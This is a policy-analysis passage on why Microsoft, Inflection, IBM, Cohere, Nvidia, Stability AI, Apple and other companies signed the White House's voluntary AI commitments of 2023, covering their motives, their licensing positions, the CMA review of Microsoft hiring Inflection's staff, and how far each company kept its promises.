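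Critics read this as an attempt to protect established companies, and their best evidence is the design of the proposal. Under the plan in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, Smith's (2023) written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, developers of highly capable models "would have to use licensed AI cloud infrastructure". Microsoft sold cloud infrastructure and was well placed to get a licence. A small cloud company that failed to get one would lose those developers as customers, and Microsoft might gain them.

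Fixed costs also favour larger companies. Suppose a developer's licence costs $50 million a year in tests, staff and paperwork. A company with $5 billion in AI sales would spend 1 per cent of its sales revenue on the licence, while a challenger with $200 million would spend 25 per cent. Microsoft's purchasing proposals had a similar bias. Shortly after promising to attest to its own customers that it followed the NIST framework, Microsoft suggested that federal agencies buy certain AI services only from suppliers that had attested to following it.

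Other details of the plan fit this reading badly. Microsoft wanted the threshold set high enough to spare the "rich ecosystem of AI models that exists today", so most small developers would never have needed a licence. OpenAI would have been among the first to need one, and delays to its models would have hurt Microsoft. Azure would have had to meet the duties on data centres. Microsoft had also become Meta's preferred partner for Llama 2 the day before the date on its fourteen promises, which a company trying to get rid of open competitors would be unlikely to do. Licensing might still have restricted a future Llama above the threshold, because one of its stated aims was to stop highly capable models from spreading to people who would misuse them.

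Microsoft's defenders can point to its consistent support for licensing. Whatever its motive, the company did not invent the position to make its signature look better, since it proposed licensing in May, two months before the pledge. In June, *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* (Smith, 2023) recommended licensing to a European audience as part of an international code. Microsoft included it in the July promises, Smith supported a Senate plan for it in September, and the company raised it again with the British government in October.

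But consistency can't settle the question, because a company whose interests stay the same will also keep asking for the same law. The May blueprint was also less independent than it looks, since Smith wrote that it responded in part to the White House's call for commitments after its meeting with the four companies. Fortune (2023) discussed Microsoft's proposal alongside Altman's Senate testimony earlier that month. Microsoft may have reached its view alone, or with OpenAI, or because officials had asked for ideas.

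The record of consistency better explains the timing, while commercial interest better explains the requirement to use licensed clouds. Microsoft could easily have had both motives. Which was stronger hardly matters for the July decision, because a company that wanted compulsory testing had no reason to refuse a voluntary pledge that committed it to less.

### Why Amazon added nothing comparable

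When the British government asked Amazon and Microsoft about the same nine subjects, Microsoft volunteered its support for licensing and Amazon did not. If large cloud companies wanted licensing to shut out smaller ones, Amazon should have wanted it too, since it had the data centres, the security staff and the government customers. Its Titan models would probably have stayed below any high threshold, so licensing would have burdened Amazon less as a developer than OpenAI. This is only weak evidence against protection of the cloud business as a full explanation for Microsoft's position, because Amazon stood to benefit from such a law even if Microsoft did all the lobbying.

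The best-documented difference is that Microsoft attended the May meeting and Amazon did not. Microsoft wrote its blueprint partly in response to that meeting, so by July it had a set of proposals ready to attach to its signature. Amazon may never have received the same request.

The two companies also had different suppliers. Microsoft's main partner had asked Congress for licensing, while Amazon's range included open models from Meta and Stability AI. Requiring a licence to release such models could be a serious obstacle, which gave Amazon a reason for caution, but it is unknown whether anyone there acted on it.

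### After Microsoft began building its own models

Microsoft now also builds its own models, partly with staff it hired from Inflection. In July 2023 it said it "may" do this, and that if it did, it would hire outside testers, write a safety plan before training a highly capable model, and publish documentation like OpenAI's. That October it was still building the capacity to organise the outside tests.

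The division of labour from 2023 therefore still makes sense for OpenAI's models, but it can't cover Microsoft's own, because there is no other developer whose results Microsoft could refer customers to. The 2023 document also sets no figure for "highly capable", so Microsoft decides when its extra promises apply.

The commercial reasoning has changed similarly. Customers still need to trust the company that handles their data, so a reputation for care is as valuable as it was in 2023. But a licensing law would now affect Microsoft more directly, because it would regulate the company as a developer as well as an owner of data centres, and a regulator could delay the release of Microsoft's own models. The law could also protect those models from newer competitors, so licensing could harm Microsoft more than it would have in 2023 and possibly benefit it more too.

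Amazon's stake in frontier models has grown even faster. In April 2026 Amazon announced another $5 billion for Anthropic, on top of the $8 billion it had already invested, with up to $20 billion more to follow if Anthropic met certain commercial milestones. Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years, and more than 100,000 customers were running Claude there. A rule that held back the next Claude would now cost Amazon money as an investor in Anthropic, as its cloud provider and as a seller of its models.

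## Inflection: a start-up among large companies

When Mustafa Suleyman went to the White House on 21 July 2023, his company, Inflection, was sixteen months old and employed about 40 people. According to Axios, the other guests included Brad Smith of Microsoft, Nick Clegg of Meta, Kent Walker of Google and Adam Selipsky, the head of Amazon's cloud business. Inflection had little reputation to protect, unlike their companies or the well-known chemical makers that joined Responsible Care, so its signature needs a different explanation.

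### Forty people and 22,000 chips

Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in March 2022, according to *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a merger decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority. Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind, the laboratory Google bought in 2014. Hoffman had co-founded LinkedIn and was an early backer of OpenAI. They set up Inflection as a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public purpose against profit.

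Inflection AI released its chatbot, Pi, in May 2023. The company called it a "kind and supportive companion" and let people use it for free on the web, on iPhones and through Meta's WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook Messenger. Shin and Kahn (2023), in *Bill Gates, along with Eric Schmidt and Nvidia, just minted another A.I*, noted that Pi did less than ChatGPT or Google's Bard, because Suleyman wanted a good listener and left out tasks such as writing software. Inflection claimed that the model behind Pi beat GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA on a range of tests, but it trailed GPT-4 and PaLM 2.

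On 29 June, three weeks before the pledge, Inflection announced that it had raised $1.3 billion from Microsoft, Hoffman, Bill Gates, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Nvidia, bringing its total to $1.525 billion. The money was a mix of cash and cloud computing credit, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft-Backed Chatbot Maker Inflection AI Raises $1.3bn*. AIwire's *OpenAI Rival Inflection AI Raises $1.3B to Enhance Its Pi Chatbot* (2023) cited a Reuters report that valued the company at around $4 billion, or roughly $100 million per employee. Microsoft thus invested in Inflection and signed the same pledge, but there is no sign that it urged Suleyman to sign.

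Inflection planned to spend much of the money on a cluster of 22,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which it was building with Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave. It estimated that the finished cluster would rank second on the main list of the world's supercomputers. In September Suleyman said that 6,000 chips were running, that all 22,000 would be ready by December, and that Inflection was adding 1,000 to 2,000 a month. Those figures are inconsistent, because adding 2,000 chips a month for four months would bring the total to only 14,000.

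Suleyman's plans for models were just as bold. In June he said the cluster would train models at least ten times larger than GPT-4, and by September he was predicting models 100 times larger than the current frontier within 18 months. A larger model isn't necessarily more powerful, but if he was even roughly right, Inflection would soon have built a model that the July scope clause covered. Meta and Amazon could think of the clause's heavier duties as remote, while Suleyman's public predictions implied that Inflection would soon face them. Either he expected to carry out those duties or he was exaggerating Inflection's prospects.

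### Suleyman on the pledge

Suleyman discussed the pledge in September 2023 while promoting his book *The Coming Wave*. Rob Wiblin interviewed him for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice non-profit with a strong interest in AI risk. Wiblin asked whether Inflection, with such a large supercomputer, was speeding up the race that Suleyman warned about. Suleyman denied it, saying that a large training run was not dangerous in itself and that others would build these models with or without him. He also presented the White House pledge as a reason for Inflection to be in the business at all. As one of the seven companies making the commitments, he said, Inflection was "at the table" and could push safety and ethics to the front of such discussions.

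Wiblin also asked which commitments should become law. Suleyman said that some of them should, and then listed three rules of his own:

- audits of the size of each company's latest model;
- a framework to stop models from coaching people in making weapons;
- a ban on using models in election campaigns.

Only the rule on weapons has a close counterpart in the July text. It goes further than that text, in which the companies promised to test for such abilities but not to remove them. Suleyman hoped that the British summit in November would put audits and the sharing of good practice "on a legislative path".

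His most striking proposal, made in a Financial Times interview published on 1 September, was that the United States should require every buyer of Nvidia's chips to accept at least the voluntary commitments, and probably more. He called the chips "an incredibly practical chokepoint" (quoted in Gordon, 2023, *U.S. should use Nvidia's powerful chips as a 'chokepoint'*). He thought Congress was very unlikely to pass a law, which may explain why he looked for another route. Nvidia, which had invested in Inflection that summer, declined to comment.

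The effect of this proposal would depend almost entirely on the word "more", because under the July text alone, a small developer could sign, buy its chips and carry on as before. Many developers also rent their computing from cloud companies, so a rule about buyers would not cover them unless the cloud companies had to impose the same condition on their customers.

Suleyman also wanted stronger measures. Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* reports that he favoured government licences for powerful AI systems and pointed to aviation, where strict licensing had made flying extremely safe. He saw no "real harm at this stage" but would "rather we act too early and slow down some innovation".

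### Long-held concern

If Suleyman signed because he feared the technology, he would probably have voiced that fear long before there was anything to gain from a White House pledge, and accepted limits on his own company.

His record on the first point is good. He told Wiblin that DeepMind made an ethics and safety board a condition of its sale to Google. He later worked for two years on an outside ethics board for Google, which collapsed within a week of its announcement in a dispute over one of its nine members. Google's parent company then dropped a plan to turn DeepMind into a separate company with a legal duty to consider everyone its decisions affected. This is his own account, but it describes years of effort for little reward. He also endorsed the extinction statement in May 2023.

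The evidence on limits is more mixed, because Suleyman worried about things Inflection was not planning to do. He feared that powerful models would spread to anyone who wanted them and, over a decade or so, that models would act autonomously or improve themselves. Inflection did not publish its models' weights. It was not working on autonomy or self-improvement either, and he thought it could be extremely successful without them. It planned to train ever larger models and keep them private, which he considered safe. Someone could sincerely believe all of this, but acting on these fears required Inflection to give up very little.

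The audits of model size are the best counterexample, because Inflection, given his plans, would have been among the first companies to face them. He already disclosed how many chips it had, and said that Google DeepMind should reveal how much computing went into its next model. But a large chip count also impresses investors and recruits, so he gave up little by disclosing it.

### A place beside larger companies

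A company of 40 people could also gain standing from the pledge. On the day of the announcement, the White House treated Inflection as the equal of Google, which could help it hire researchers, raise money and get access to officials. If its founder signed for this reason, we would expect him to mention the larger companies that signed with him and to join similar schemes later.

Suleyman reminded Wiblin that only seven companies had signed. He told Axios that the new AI leaders were more responsible than the heads of older technology and social media firms, and that "we've all set up public benefit corporations", but Axios pointed out that OpenAI was a non-profit with a for-profit subsidiary. In the autumn, Inflection endorsed another voluntary code, from the G7 group of wealthy democracies, in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*.

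The chip proposal fits this explanation badly. If the pledge was valuable because few companies had made it, Suleyman had no reason to want every buyer of Nvidia chips to make it too.

His concern about safety is also hard to separate from a desire for standing. By his own account, he wanted to be included in the discussion so that he could put safety at the front of it, but a founder with either motive would have accepted the invitation.

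### Rules that bind rivals

A founder seeking an advantage over rivals would favour rules that burden them more than they burden his own company. The chip proposal, in its minimum form, is such a rule, because Inflection had already signed the pledges and would have had nothing more to do.

Suleyman's views on open models are better evidence. He wanted to discuss restricting the release of future models, and such restrictions would have constrained Meta but not Inflection. He admitted that this was "a bit of a total conflict of interest" for someone who had raised so much money, but said he still believed he was right and hoped that other people would make the argument. He also told Wiblin that Llama 2 had not materially increased the risk of catastrophe and that it was good to have such models available, which he would have been unlikely to volunteer if he were trying to hold Meta back.

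His objection concerned models 100 to 10,000 times larger than those of 2023. He forecast that Inflection would reach the bottom of that range within 18 months. If governments had restricted only the publishing of such models, Meta could not have given them away, but Inflection could still have built and run its own.

One objection to this explanation is that the fixed costs of a licence usually hurt start-ups most, so a start-up that asks for licensing seems to act against its own interest.

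Inflection, however, was unusually well funded for a start-up. Suppose again that a licence costs $50 million a year. Before its June 2023 funding round, Inflection had raised $225 million in total, and one year's licence would have taken 22 per cent of that. After the round, it would have taken about 3 per cent of the new total. Start-ups without such backers would have struggled far more to pay, and some of them were competing with Inflection for users and staff.

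But Inflection's wealth protected it less than these percentages suggest. The company needed the money for chips, and it could not pay lawyers with cloud credit. Hiring ten compliance officers would have increased its staff by a quarter. It also had little or no income to replace what it spent. Microsoft later told the CMA that it believed Inflection had not yet made money from its products. Inflection also did not fit Salop and Scheffman's theory of raising rivals' costs, since it was not a dominant firm and offered Pi for free.

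Suleyman's statements are therefore better evidence that concern and standing motivated him than that he planned to burden rivals. He said himself that his position on open models would have helped Inflection, but there is little evidence that he signed for that reason.

### The safety policy of October 2023

In the autumn the British government encouraged frontier developers to publish their safety policies before its summit, as its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) explains. Inflection AI's *Our Policy on Frontier Safety*, dated 30 October 2023, covers nine subjects and refers to the July commitments several times.

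Some of Inflection's work went beyond what the pledge then required. The scope clause almost certainly left Pi out, but Inflection had started a small, closed programme that invited security researchers to attack its systems, and it planned to open the programme more widely by the end of the year. It had also consulted mental health professionals about sensitive conversations, a sensible precaution for a chatbot that people confided in. It had begun to investigate whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. A safety team that did not answer to the product staff could delay a launch or scrap a feature.

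The policy is weaker on the large models that Suleyman was promising. Inflection said it would scale up in steps and check that each step was safe, but it did not name any ability that would make it stop training. The launch standards it mentioned covered harmful information, hateful conduct and explicit content.

Much of this work was invisible to outsiders, so a company that cared only about its image would have had less reason to do it. But the only source for it is a document that Inflection itself published for a government summit.

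### Microsoft hires the staff

On 19 March 2024, less than five months after these promises, Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman as chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI, and Simonyan as its chief scientist. Nearly all of their colleagues at Inflection also moved to Microsoft.

According to the CMA, Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property, and separately for a promise that Inflection and its shareholders would not sue over the hiring. It also increased its existing line of credit to Inflection and gained access to computing clusters. The CMA removed the sums from the published decision. Microsoft did not buy Inflection itself, and said it hadn't wanted to because it had its own chatbot, Copilot, and no use for a second one.

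The CMA opened an inquiry on 16 July 2024 and cleared the deal on 4 September (*Microsoft / Inflection inquiry*, 2024). Microsoft argued that it had merely recruited people on an open labour market. The CMA disagreed and treated the deal as a merger. It reasoned that models go out of date quickly without the people who develop them, so the team and its knowledge were the core of the business. The law firm Weil noted that the CMA had not previously considered a hiring deal of this kind.

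The CMA also found that the merger was unlikely to reduce competition substantially, because Inflection had been a weak competitor. In February 2024 Pi ranked tenth among 14 chatbots by British web visits, with a share of less than 5 per cent, while ChatGPT had more than 60 per cent. Pi's share was not growing, and rivals told the CMA that they did not see its emotional intelligence as a serious threat. Despite its funding, Inflection had not found enough users, and Microsoft doubted that their subscriptions could pay for developing new models.

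Inflection's struggle to attract users fits the explanation that it signed to gain standing, since it needed recognition from elsewhere. But it had only just launched Pi when it signed, and Suleyman could not have known how Pi would do.

What remained of the company turned to business customers. Under a new chief executive, Sean White, it offered them its existing model, Inflection 2.5, including through Microsoft's cloud. In August 2024 it announced a limit on free messages to Pi, to save computing power while it built up its business service.

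### A pledge without a frontier model

The July text doesn't cover what happens to a company's promises when the staff who would have kept them leave for other jobs. The duties tied to the scope clause continue, but Inflection could meet them without taking any action as long as it built no new frontier model. It still had to meet the looser duties, which a small software firm could do cheaply.

In this case the gap did little damage, because Suleyman's team moved to Microsoft, which had made the same commitments and had promised outside tests for any highly capable models of its own. But Microsoft did not take over the separate promises in Inflection's safety policy, such as the wider reward programme. If the staff had gone to a company that had never signed, the pledge would have stayed with Inflection while the ability to build dangerous models moved elsewhere. The CMA dealt with the same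 problem in competition law by looking at where the team had gone rather than who owned the company, but nobody was responsible for doing so for the voluntary commitments.

In May 2024, two months after its founders left, Inflection signed another set of pledges, the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks for severe risks before the next summit, in France. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had published such policies by December 2025, and Inflection is not one of them. Inflection appears to have broken its promise, though a company that no longer trained frontier models would have had little to put in the document.

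## The companies that joined in September 2023 and Apple in 2024

Inflection signed while promising models far larger than GPT-4, but most of the nine companies that signed later didn't make their money from building large models. Adobe sold creative software. Salesforce and IBM sold software and services to other businesses, as did Cohere, a start-up that trained its own language models. Palantir and Scale AI worked for government, and Nvidia made the chips that developers used to train their models. Stability AI published the weights of a popular image generator, and Apple was preparing its first generative AI product.

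Some of these companies were at least as sceptical as Meta about extreme AI risks. Cohere's chief executive thought debates about extinction were absurd, and Nvidia's chief scientist dismissed uncontrollable AI as science fiction on the day his company signed. But the pledge covered testing, labelling and reporting, work that many of the nine companies already did or even sold.

### Adobe and Scale AI

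Adobe gave the most specific reason. Its general counsel, Dana Rao, told Axios that Adobe had worked on responsible AI for four years (*More tech companies take White House AI safety pledge*, 2023). He pointed to the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led project that identifies content created or edited with AI. To push such efforts further, he said, "We need that momentum from the White House."

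The fifth commitment, on marking AI-made images and sound, involves much the same thing, and Adobe had good reason to want other companies to accept it. If half of 1,000 images online come from AI and companies label only 5 per cent of those, 475 of the 975 unlabelled images are still artificial, so a viewer can learn almost nothing from a missing label. If companies label 95 per cent, only 25 of the 525 unlabelled images are artificial. Adobe's labels therefore become more useful as competitors adopt them. Stability AI was already adopting them. In a letter to two senators that May, it showed a sample label it had made with the Initiative's open-source software (Stability AI, 2023).

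Axios reported that Adobe was urging the other signatories to support the FAIR Act, a proposed law to protect people's rights over digital copies of their likeness, so Adobe wasn't trying to keep Congress from legislating on AI either.

Scale AI supplied data to leading model developers and tested their models. *Our Commitments to Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scale's statement on the pledges, said that keeping them depended on "robust foundation model testing and evaluation", which was part of its business. The White House had already chosen Scale to build the platform for a large public red-teaming exercise at DEF CON, a hacker conference. A pledge that made red-teaming normal would probably bring Scale more customers. The statement mentions no large model of Scale's own to which the testing duty might apply.

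Scale AI's founder, Alexandr Wang, gave a different reason: developers must understand the weaknesses of language models to improve them. He may well have believed it, since someone who thinks testing is important might both start a testing business and sign a pledge to test.

### IBM, Salesforce and Cohere

IBM rejected the main idea behind the frontier-risk framing. Montgomery (2023), in *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM*, told the Senate subcommittee that heard Altman in May that Congress should regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. She compared AI to a wrench that people can use to build either a desk or an aeroplane, which have different rules because they serve different purposes.

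Her plan would apply light rules to a chatbot that recommends restaurants and stricter ones to a system that supports credit or employment decisions. Companies would have to assess the effects of the latter and test it for bias. She thought it would be a "serious error" to abandon this approach because of the new chatbots. She also opposed the March open letter's call for a six-month pause, because "these systems are within our control today".

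IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, set out the company's opposition to licensing in September, the month it signed. A later IBM policy document repeats his position that licensing would be "a serious blow to open innovation" and could let established firms capture the regulator. IBM still wanted the law to hold companies liable for harm from the AI they make or use. It argued for this in an opinion piece published by IT-Online, where it also warned against another Section 230, the US law that shields websites from liability for their users' posts. Liability for AI would have exposed IBM and its customers to lawsuits, so a wish to avoid costs doesn't fully explain its position.

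Licensing could have hurt IBM's business, though. Montgomery later said that the company focused on helping clients become "AI creators", and a client that needed a government licence to build or adapt a model might decide against it. IBM and Microsoft therefore had different interests in licensing as well as different arguments about it, but they could make the same pledge because it didn't cover licensing.

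IBM appears to have had two reasons to sign. In May, Montgomery told senators that trustworthiness was essential to AI adoption and that customers would "vote with their wallets". She also wanted IBM to be included. In the Tyler Morning Telegraph's *IBM exec explains the difference between it and prominent AI competitors*, she said that everyone should have "a seat at the table", not only a handful of the largest technology companies. The White House had left IBM out of the May meeting of four chief executives and the July announcement. Montgomery wasn't directly explaining the signature in either remark, but both are consistent with it.

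Government contracts may also have been an attraction. When President Biden issued his executive order in October, Krishna praised its attention to federal purchasing, which he thought could set a standard for trustworthy AI (*IBM CEO Welcomes US Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*). He didn't connect this with the September pledge.

Although IBM opposed licensing, Krishna told Armitage (2023) in October that the use of AI for bioterrorism and cyberattacks was "a good topic to worry about". He disagreed with supporters of licensing mainly about the remedy, and that has changed little. PYMNTS reported that in a 2026 interview he accepted government scrutiny if it was quick, but still thought the main question was whether each industry used AI responsibly.

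Salesforce's reason for signing is unknown. The White House, Axios and FedScoop named it as a signatory but didn't quote anyone from the company. Its customers presumably cared about trust as much as IBM's did, but it is only a guess that this is why Salesforce signed.

Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, was far more hostile than IBM to talk of catastrophe. In June 2023 he called constant debate about a takeover by superintelligent AI "an absurd use of our time" (Mollman, 2023). He thought such a takeover extremely unlikely and the proposed pause impossible to carry out. He worried instead about fake social media accounts that could make an opinion look popular, and about chatbots giving medical advice without a doctor's supervision.

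Sara Hooker, who ran the company's non-profit research lab, was also sceptical. She said in The Logic's *Cohere for AI head urges ‘a more serious discussion’ on AI risk* that she had not signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction because a text short enough to read out during a panel discussion was too short for the subject.

Cohere continued to dismiss existential fears about AI after signing the pledge. In October it told the Senate that these fears were a distraction, and perhaps "a convenient distraction for incumbents". The same submission, Cohere's *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), calls the company a "frontier" developer and says on its first page that it was the only developer of large language models to have signed both the White House pledge and Canada's voluntary code. In November, Gomez was still writing that Cohere was not distracted by stories of "doomsdays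 and terminators", according to BNN Bloomberg (2023).

Cohere's October submission suggests why such a company would want to sign. Cohere wanted federal agencies to buy AI from a range of suppliers, especially newer companies. It also suggested tax credits for businesses that bought from newcomers, and regulation proportional to a company's scale and sophistication. A cautious official or bank might hesitate to buy from a start-up, and two government-backed pledges offered some reassurance. Like Inflection, Cohere could use its signature to appear alongside much larger companies, though its founder did not share Suleyman's fear of the technology.

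### Nvidia and Palantir

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, testified to the same Senate subcommittee on 12 September. He defined frontier models as future systems that would vastly exceed anything then available. He warned that they might have unexpected abilities that are hard to detect, and said developers should therefore not release them before they are safe. This much was similar to OpenAI's position. But in *Testimony of Bill Dally, Chief Scientist and Head of Research, NVIDIA*, Dally (2023) also dismissed the fear that such models would escape human control, saying that "uncontrollable artificial general intelligence is science fiction, not reality". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work.

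He argued that an AI can do only what people train it to do and can affect only what they connect it to. A model might explain how to drive, but it couldn't take over a car without some connection to one. This argument depends on developers knowing what a model has learned and keeping track of its connections, but Dally had just said that a frontier model's abilities might surprise them. Someone who relies on limited connections for safety therefore has good reason to want the testing in the commitments, which covers how models interact with other systems and use tools, including whether they can control physical systems.

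Dally called the pledge "a solid start", and Nvidia cited its existing risk guidelines for AI models and its free software for keeping chatbots' answers appropriate in an announcement. None of the eight commitments restricts the sale of chips, Nvidia's main business.

Eleven days before Dally testified, Suleyman had proposed using Nvidia's chips as a "chokepoint" by selling them only to companies that signed the pledges. Dally didn't mention Suleyman, but he told the senators that no company controls a "chokepoint" to AI development, because developers abroad had alternatives. Whether or not he was right, Nvidia had an obvious interest in making that argument, since under Suleyman's rule it would have lost any customer that refused to sign.

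Dally did support licences for AI services in high-risk fields such as medicine and banking, where providers already need licences. That would put the burden on the service providers, whereas Microsoft's plan would have put it on the developers who train the largest models and the data centres they use for training. Both were important customers for Nvidia's chips.

By September 2026 Nvidia's leadership talked about AGI differently. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that "AGI has arrived" and promised 400,000 more chips on the same day that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Huang did not contradict Dally outright, because Dally had denied only that AGI would be uncontrollable. But Nvidia had by then accepted the other part of the old fear, that AGI would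 arrive, which was good for chip sales.

FedScoop's *Eight more tech companies join White House commitment to manage AI risks* reports that Akash Jain, who ran Palantir's US government business, welcomed talks between industry and policymakers as a foundation for "safeguards without stopping AI development". In the same remarks, he called good AI governance essential for open competition and American leadership in technology. He seems to have opposed a pause, but he gave no opinion on whether advanced AI might be catastrophic. Palantir also had reason to keep the goodwill of the US government, its customer, though Jain did not give that as a reason.

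### What each sceptic could accept

None of the four companies had to give up its objection to sign.

| Company | Objection in 2023 | Promises that suited it | Promise that suited it least |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Government should regulate uses, without licences | Reporting suitable and unsuitable uses; research on bias | Extra duties for more powerful models, though the pledge creates no law |
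| Cohere | Talk of extinction distracts from present harms | Research on bias and privacy; reporting a model's limits | Testing for self-replication, though only where relevant |
| Nvidia | Uncontrollable AGI is science fiction | Testing new models before release | Sharing information on dangerous capabilities, though Dally expected some surprises |
| Palantir | Safeguards should not stop development | All eight, since none requires a company to stop | None |

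The September text was also easier for these companies to accept than the July one. It referred to a model's "use case", a term Montgomery had used repeatedly in May. It also allowed for companies' different roles, as did Stability AI's letter to the senators, which listed seven kinds of participant in an AI system, from cloud providers to social media platforms. No published account of the drafting establishes whether the September companies influenced the wording or officials used phrases that were common in Washington that year.

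### Stability AI and Meta

Stability AI published its models' weights and defended the practice with several of Meta's arguments, including that it let outsiders find flaws and small firms compete. It differed sharply from Meta on extreme risk. Emad Mostaque, its chief executive at the time, signed both the March 2023 letter calling for a pause (Kahn, 2023) and the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement.

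Mostaque did not think disaster was likely. He expected advanced AI to find people boring and leave them alone, as in the film *Her*, but told the BBC that he "could be wrong" (reported in Fortune, 2023). He also asked what would happen if AI agents that people couldn't control spread across the internet.

He reconciled this concern with open release by distinguishing Stability AI's models from much more powerful ones. In his letter to the senators, he wrote that the company built practical tools and was not on "a quest for godlike intelligence". Its first language models had three billion and seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, including its weights), compared with 175 billion for the older GPT-3. He accepted that "extremely powerful models" might need extra safeguards. He suggested that the government consider security guidelines for their developers and have cloud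 companies report very large training runs.

This position was coherent, and also convenient. The pause would have applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4, which were far beyond the language models Stability AI had released, so it would have held back larger competitors while Mostaque continued his work. He also mentioned signing the pause letter in the opening lines of his letter to the senators, so he evidently expected it to help his reputation. But there is some reason to think he was sincere, since he proposed safeguards for powerful models while asking the same senators to promote open ones.

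After signing the White House pledge, the company sounded more like Meta. Late in 2023, *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum on Transparency, Explainability*, by its head of public policy, Brooks, argued that existing AI should remain "a presumptively open technology". Brooks urged caution over mandatory audits, disclosure and licensing, which he thought would most burden people who share open models. He wanted governments to invest in addressing everyday risks as well as frontier ones. Mostaque, the chief executive, had also promoted open models in his May letter, so the two men did not completely disagree, but Brooks's statement gave little sign that Mostaque had called for a pause.

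Publishing model weights therefore did not always go with doubting extreme risk. Meta did both, but Stability AI published weights under a chief executive who took the risk seriously, and Cohere, which sold its models to businesses, thought the risk was a distraction. Meta and Stability AI both needed a pledge that let them keep publishing. The July text that Meta signed and the September text that Stability AI signed both allowed this, because the commitment to protect weights covers only unreleased ones.

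In a statement before the British summit, Stability AI said it was committed to developing open models safely and gave the pledge as an example. It could honestly present its signature as part of its case for openness. The pledge also required more of Stability AI than of Meta. Under the September scope clause, Stability AI could have to test and report on any new model that beat its own best, even one far weaker than GPT-4. But the clause is hard to apply to a company that makes image, audio, video and language models, because if its most advanced model writes text, nobody can easily say whether a new image generator is "overall more powerful".

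The labelling promise was the hardest for Stability AI to carry out fully. Brooks reported that the company added invisible watermarks and records of origin to images people made through its own services, but people could also download its models and run them elsewhere. By the company's count, developers had downloaded its models more than 100 million times, and its image models were behind as much as 80 per cent of AI-generated pictures. Labelling only the images made through its own services could miss a large share of what its models produced.

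### Apple

Apple joined on 26 July 2024, as it prepared to launch Apple Intelligence, a set of generative AI features. Cabral (2024) linked the two events in *Apple joins US programme for AI safety in lead-up to its Gen*. So did Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, who called the signature "a natural outgrowth" of the products Apple had announced in June (Tech Brew, *Apple is the latest tech giant to sign onto White House’s AI*, 2024).

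That explains the timing better than the motive, and it comes from an official who wanted the pledges to look successful. Neither article quotes Apple. With no generative AI product in July 2023, Apple would have had little to test or label, which is enough to explain its absence then. A year later it was about to offer such a product to a vast number of customers, and Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had all signed, so a reporter could easily have asked why Apple had not.

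Fear of new legislation is a poor explanation for why Apple signed in July 2024, when a new law seemed unlikely. Tech Brew reported that efforts in Congress seemed to have lost momentum before the election, and that Republicans had promised to repeal Biden's executive order if Donald Trump won. Buchanan doubted that Congress would pass much that year.

### Whether it was easier to join later

Joining later was not clearly easier. The September companies avoided weeks of negotiation and got softer wording on testing, but the new scope clause applied to their own improved models, however modest. Scale AI and Nvidia could sign with little difficulty because the pledge hardly applied to what they sold. Cohere and Stability AI, which trained a succession of models, could expect it to apply to nearly every major release.

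There is better evidence that companies increasingly expected one another to sign. Axios reported "growing industry momentum" in September, and by the following summer Buchanan was calling the commitments the "cornerstone" of responsible AI innovation. The September announcement also came while officials were still drafting the executive order, and a day before senators were to hear from technology executives, including Krishna and Huang, at a private forum. A company that wanted to lobby the officials or the senators would have found it awkward to explain why it hadn't signed.

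Not all the September companies resemble the late joiners in Climate Challenge, which did little after signing. Adobe had spent years on labelling, and Scale AI was testing other firms' models before the White House asked it to do anything. Both joined late because they were not in the first group that officials approached, and nothing suggests they had held back.

A refusal would help test these explanations, but none has come to light. The White House did not name any company that declined in September, and neither Axios nor FedScoop reported one. AI21 Labs, whose models Amazon sold, and Elon Musk's xAI are missing from all three groups of signatories, but that doesn't show that either was invited. If some companies privately declined, the published list makes the pledge look easier to accept than it was.

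## How far each company kept the pledge

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the sixteen companies on the evidence they had published by the end of 2024 that they were keeping their promises. The average score was 52 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. Meta, where senior people had ridiculed fears of extreme risk, scored far higher than Inflection, whose founder had worried about the technology for years. The scores depend on what the companies chose to publish, so they are an uncertain guide to what the companies did and an even less reliable guide to their motives.

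### The companies' own account

In July 2024, a year after the first pledges, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each commitment. All but Inflection, which had lost nearly all its staff to Microsoft four months earlier, replied. Wang and colleagues write that the magazine found evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and investment in safety research, but less evidence that companies were sharing information, rewarding outsiders who found flaws or reporting to the public.

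Merve Hickok, a lecturer at the University of Michigan School of Information, saw some good practices in the companies' own products but thought they were "nowhere near where we need them to be in terms of good governance". Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, which drew on work by the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, called adherence to the pledge "patchy".

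Some companies also assessed themselves generously in other documents. Meta claimed it had kept the promise to share information by publishing its models' abilities and limits. Wang and colleagues counted that as public reporting, and gave credit for sharing only when a company passed on information that wasn't already public. Salesforce cited a bug bounty programme but never said that the programme covered its AI systems.

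### Thirty yes-or-no questions

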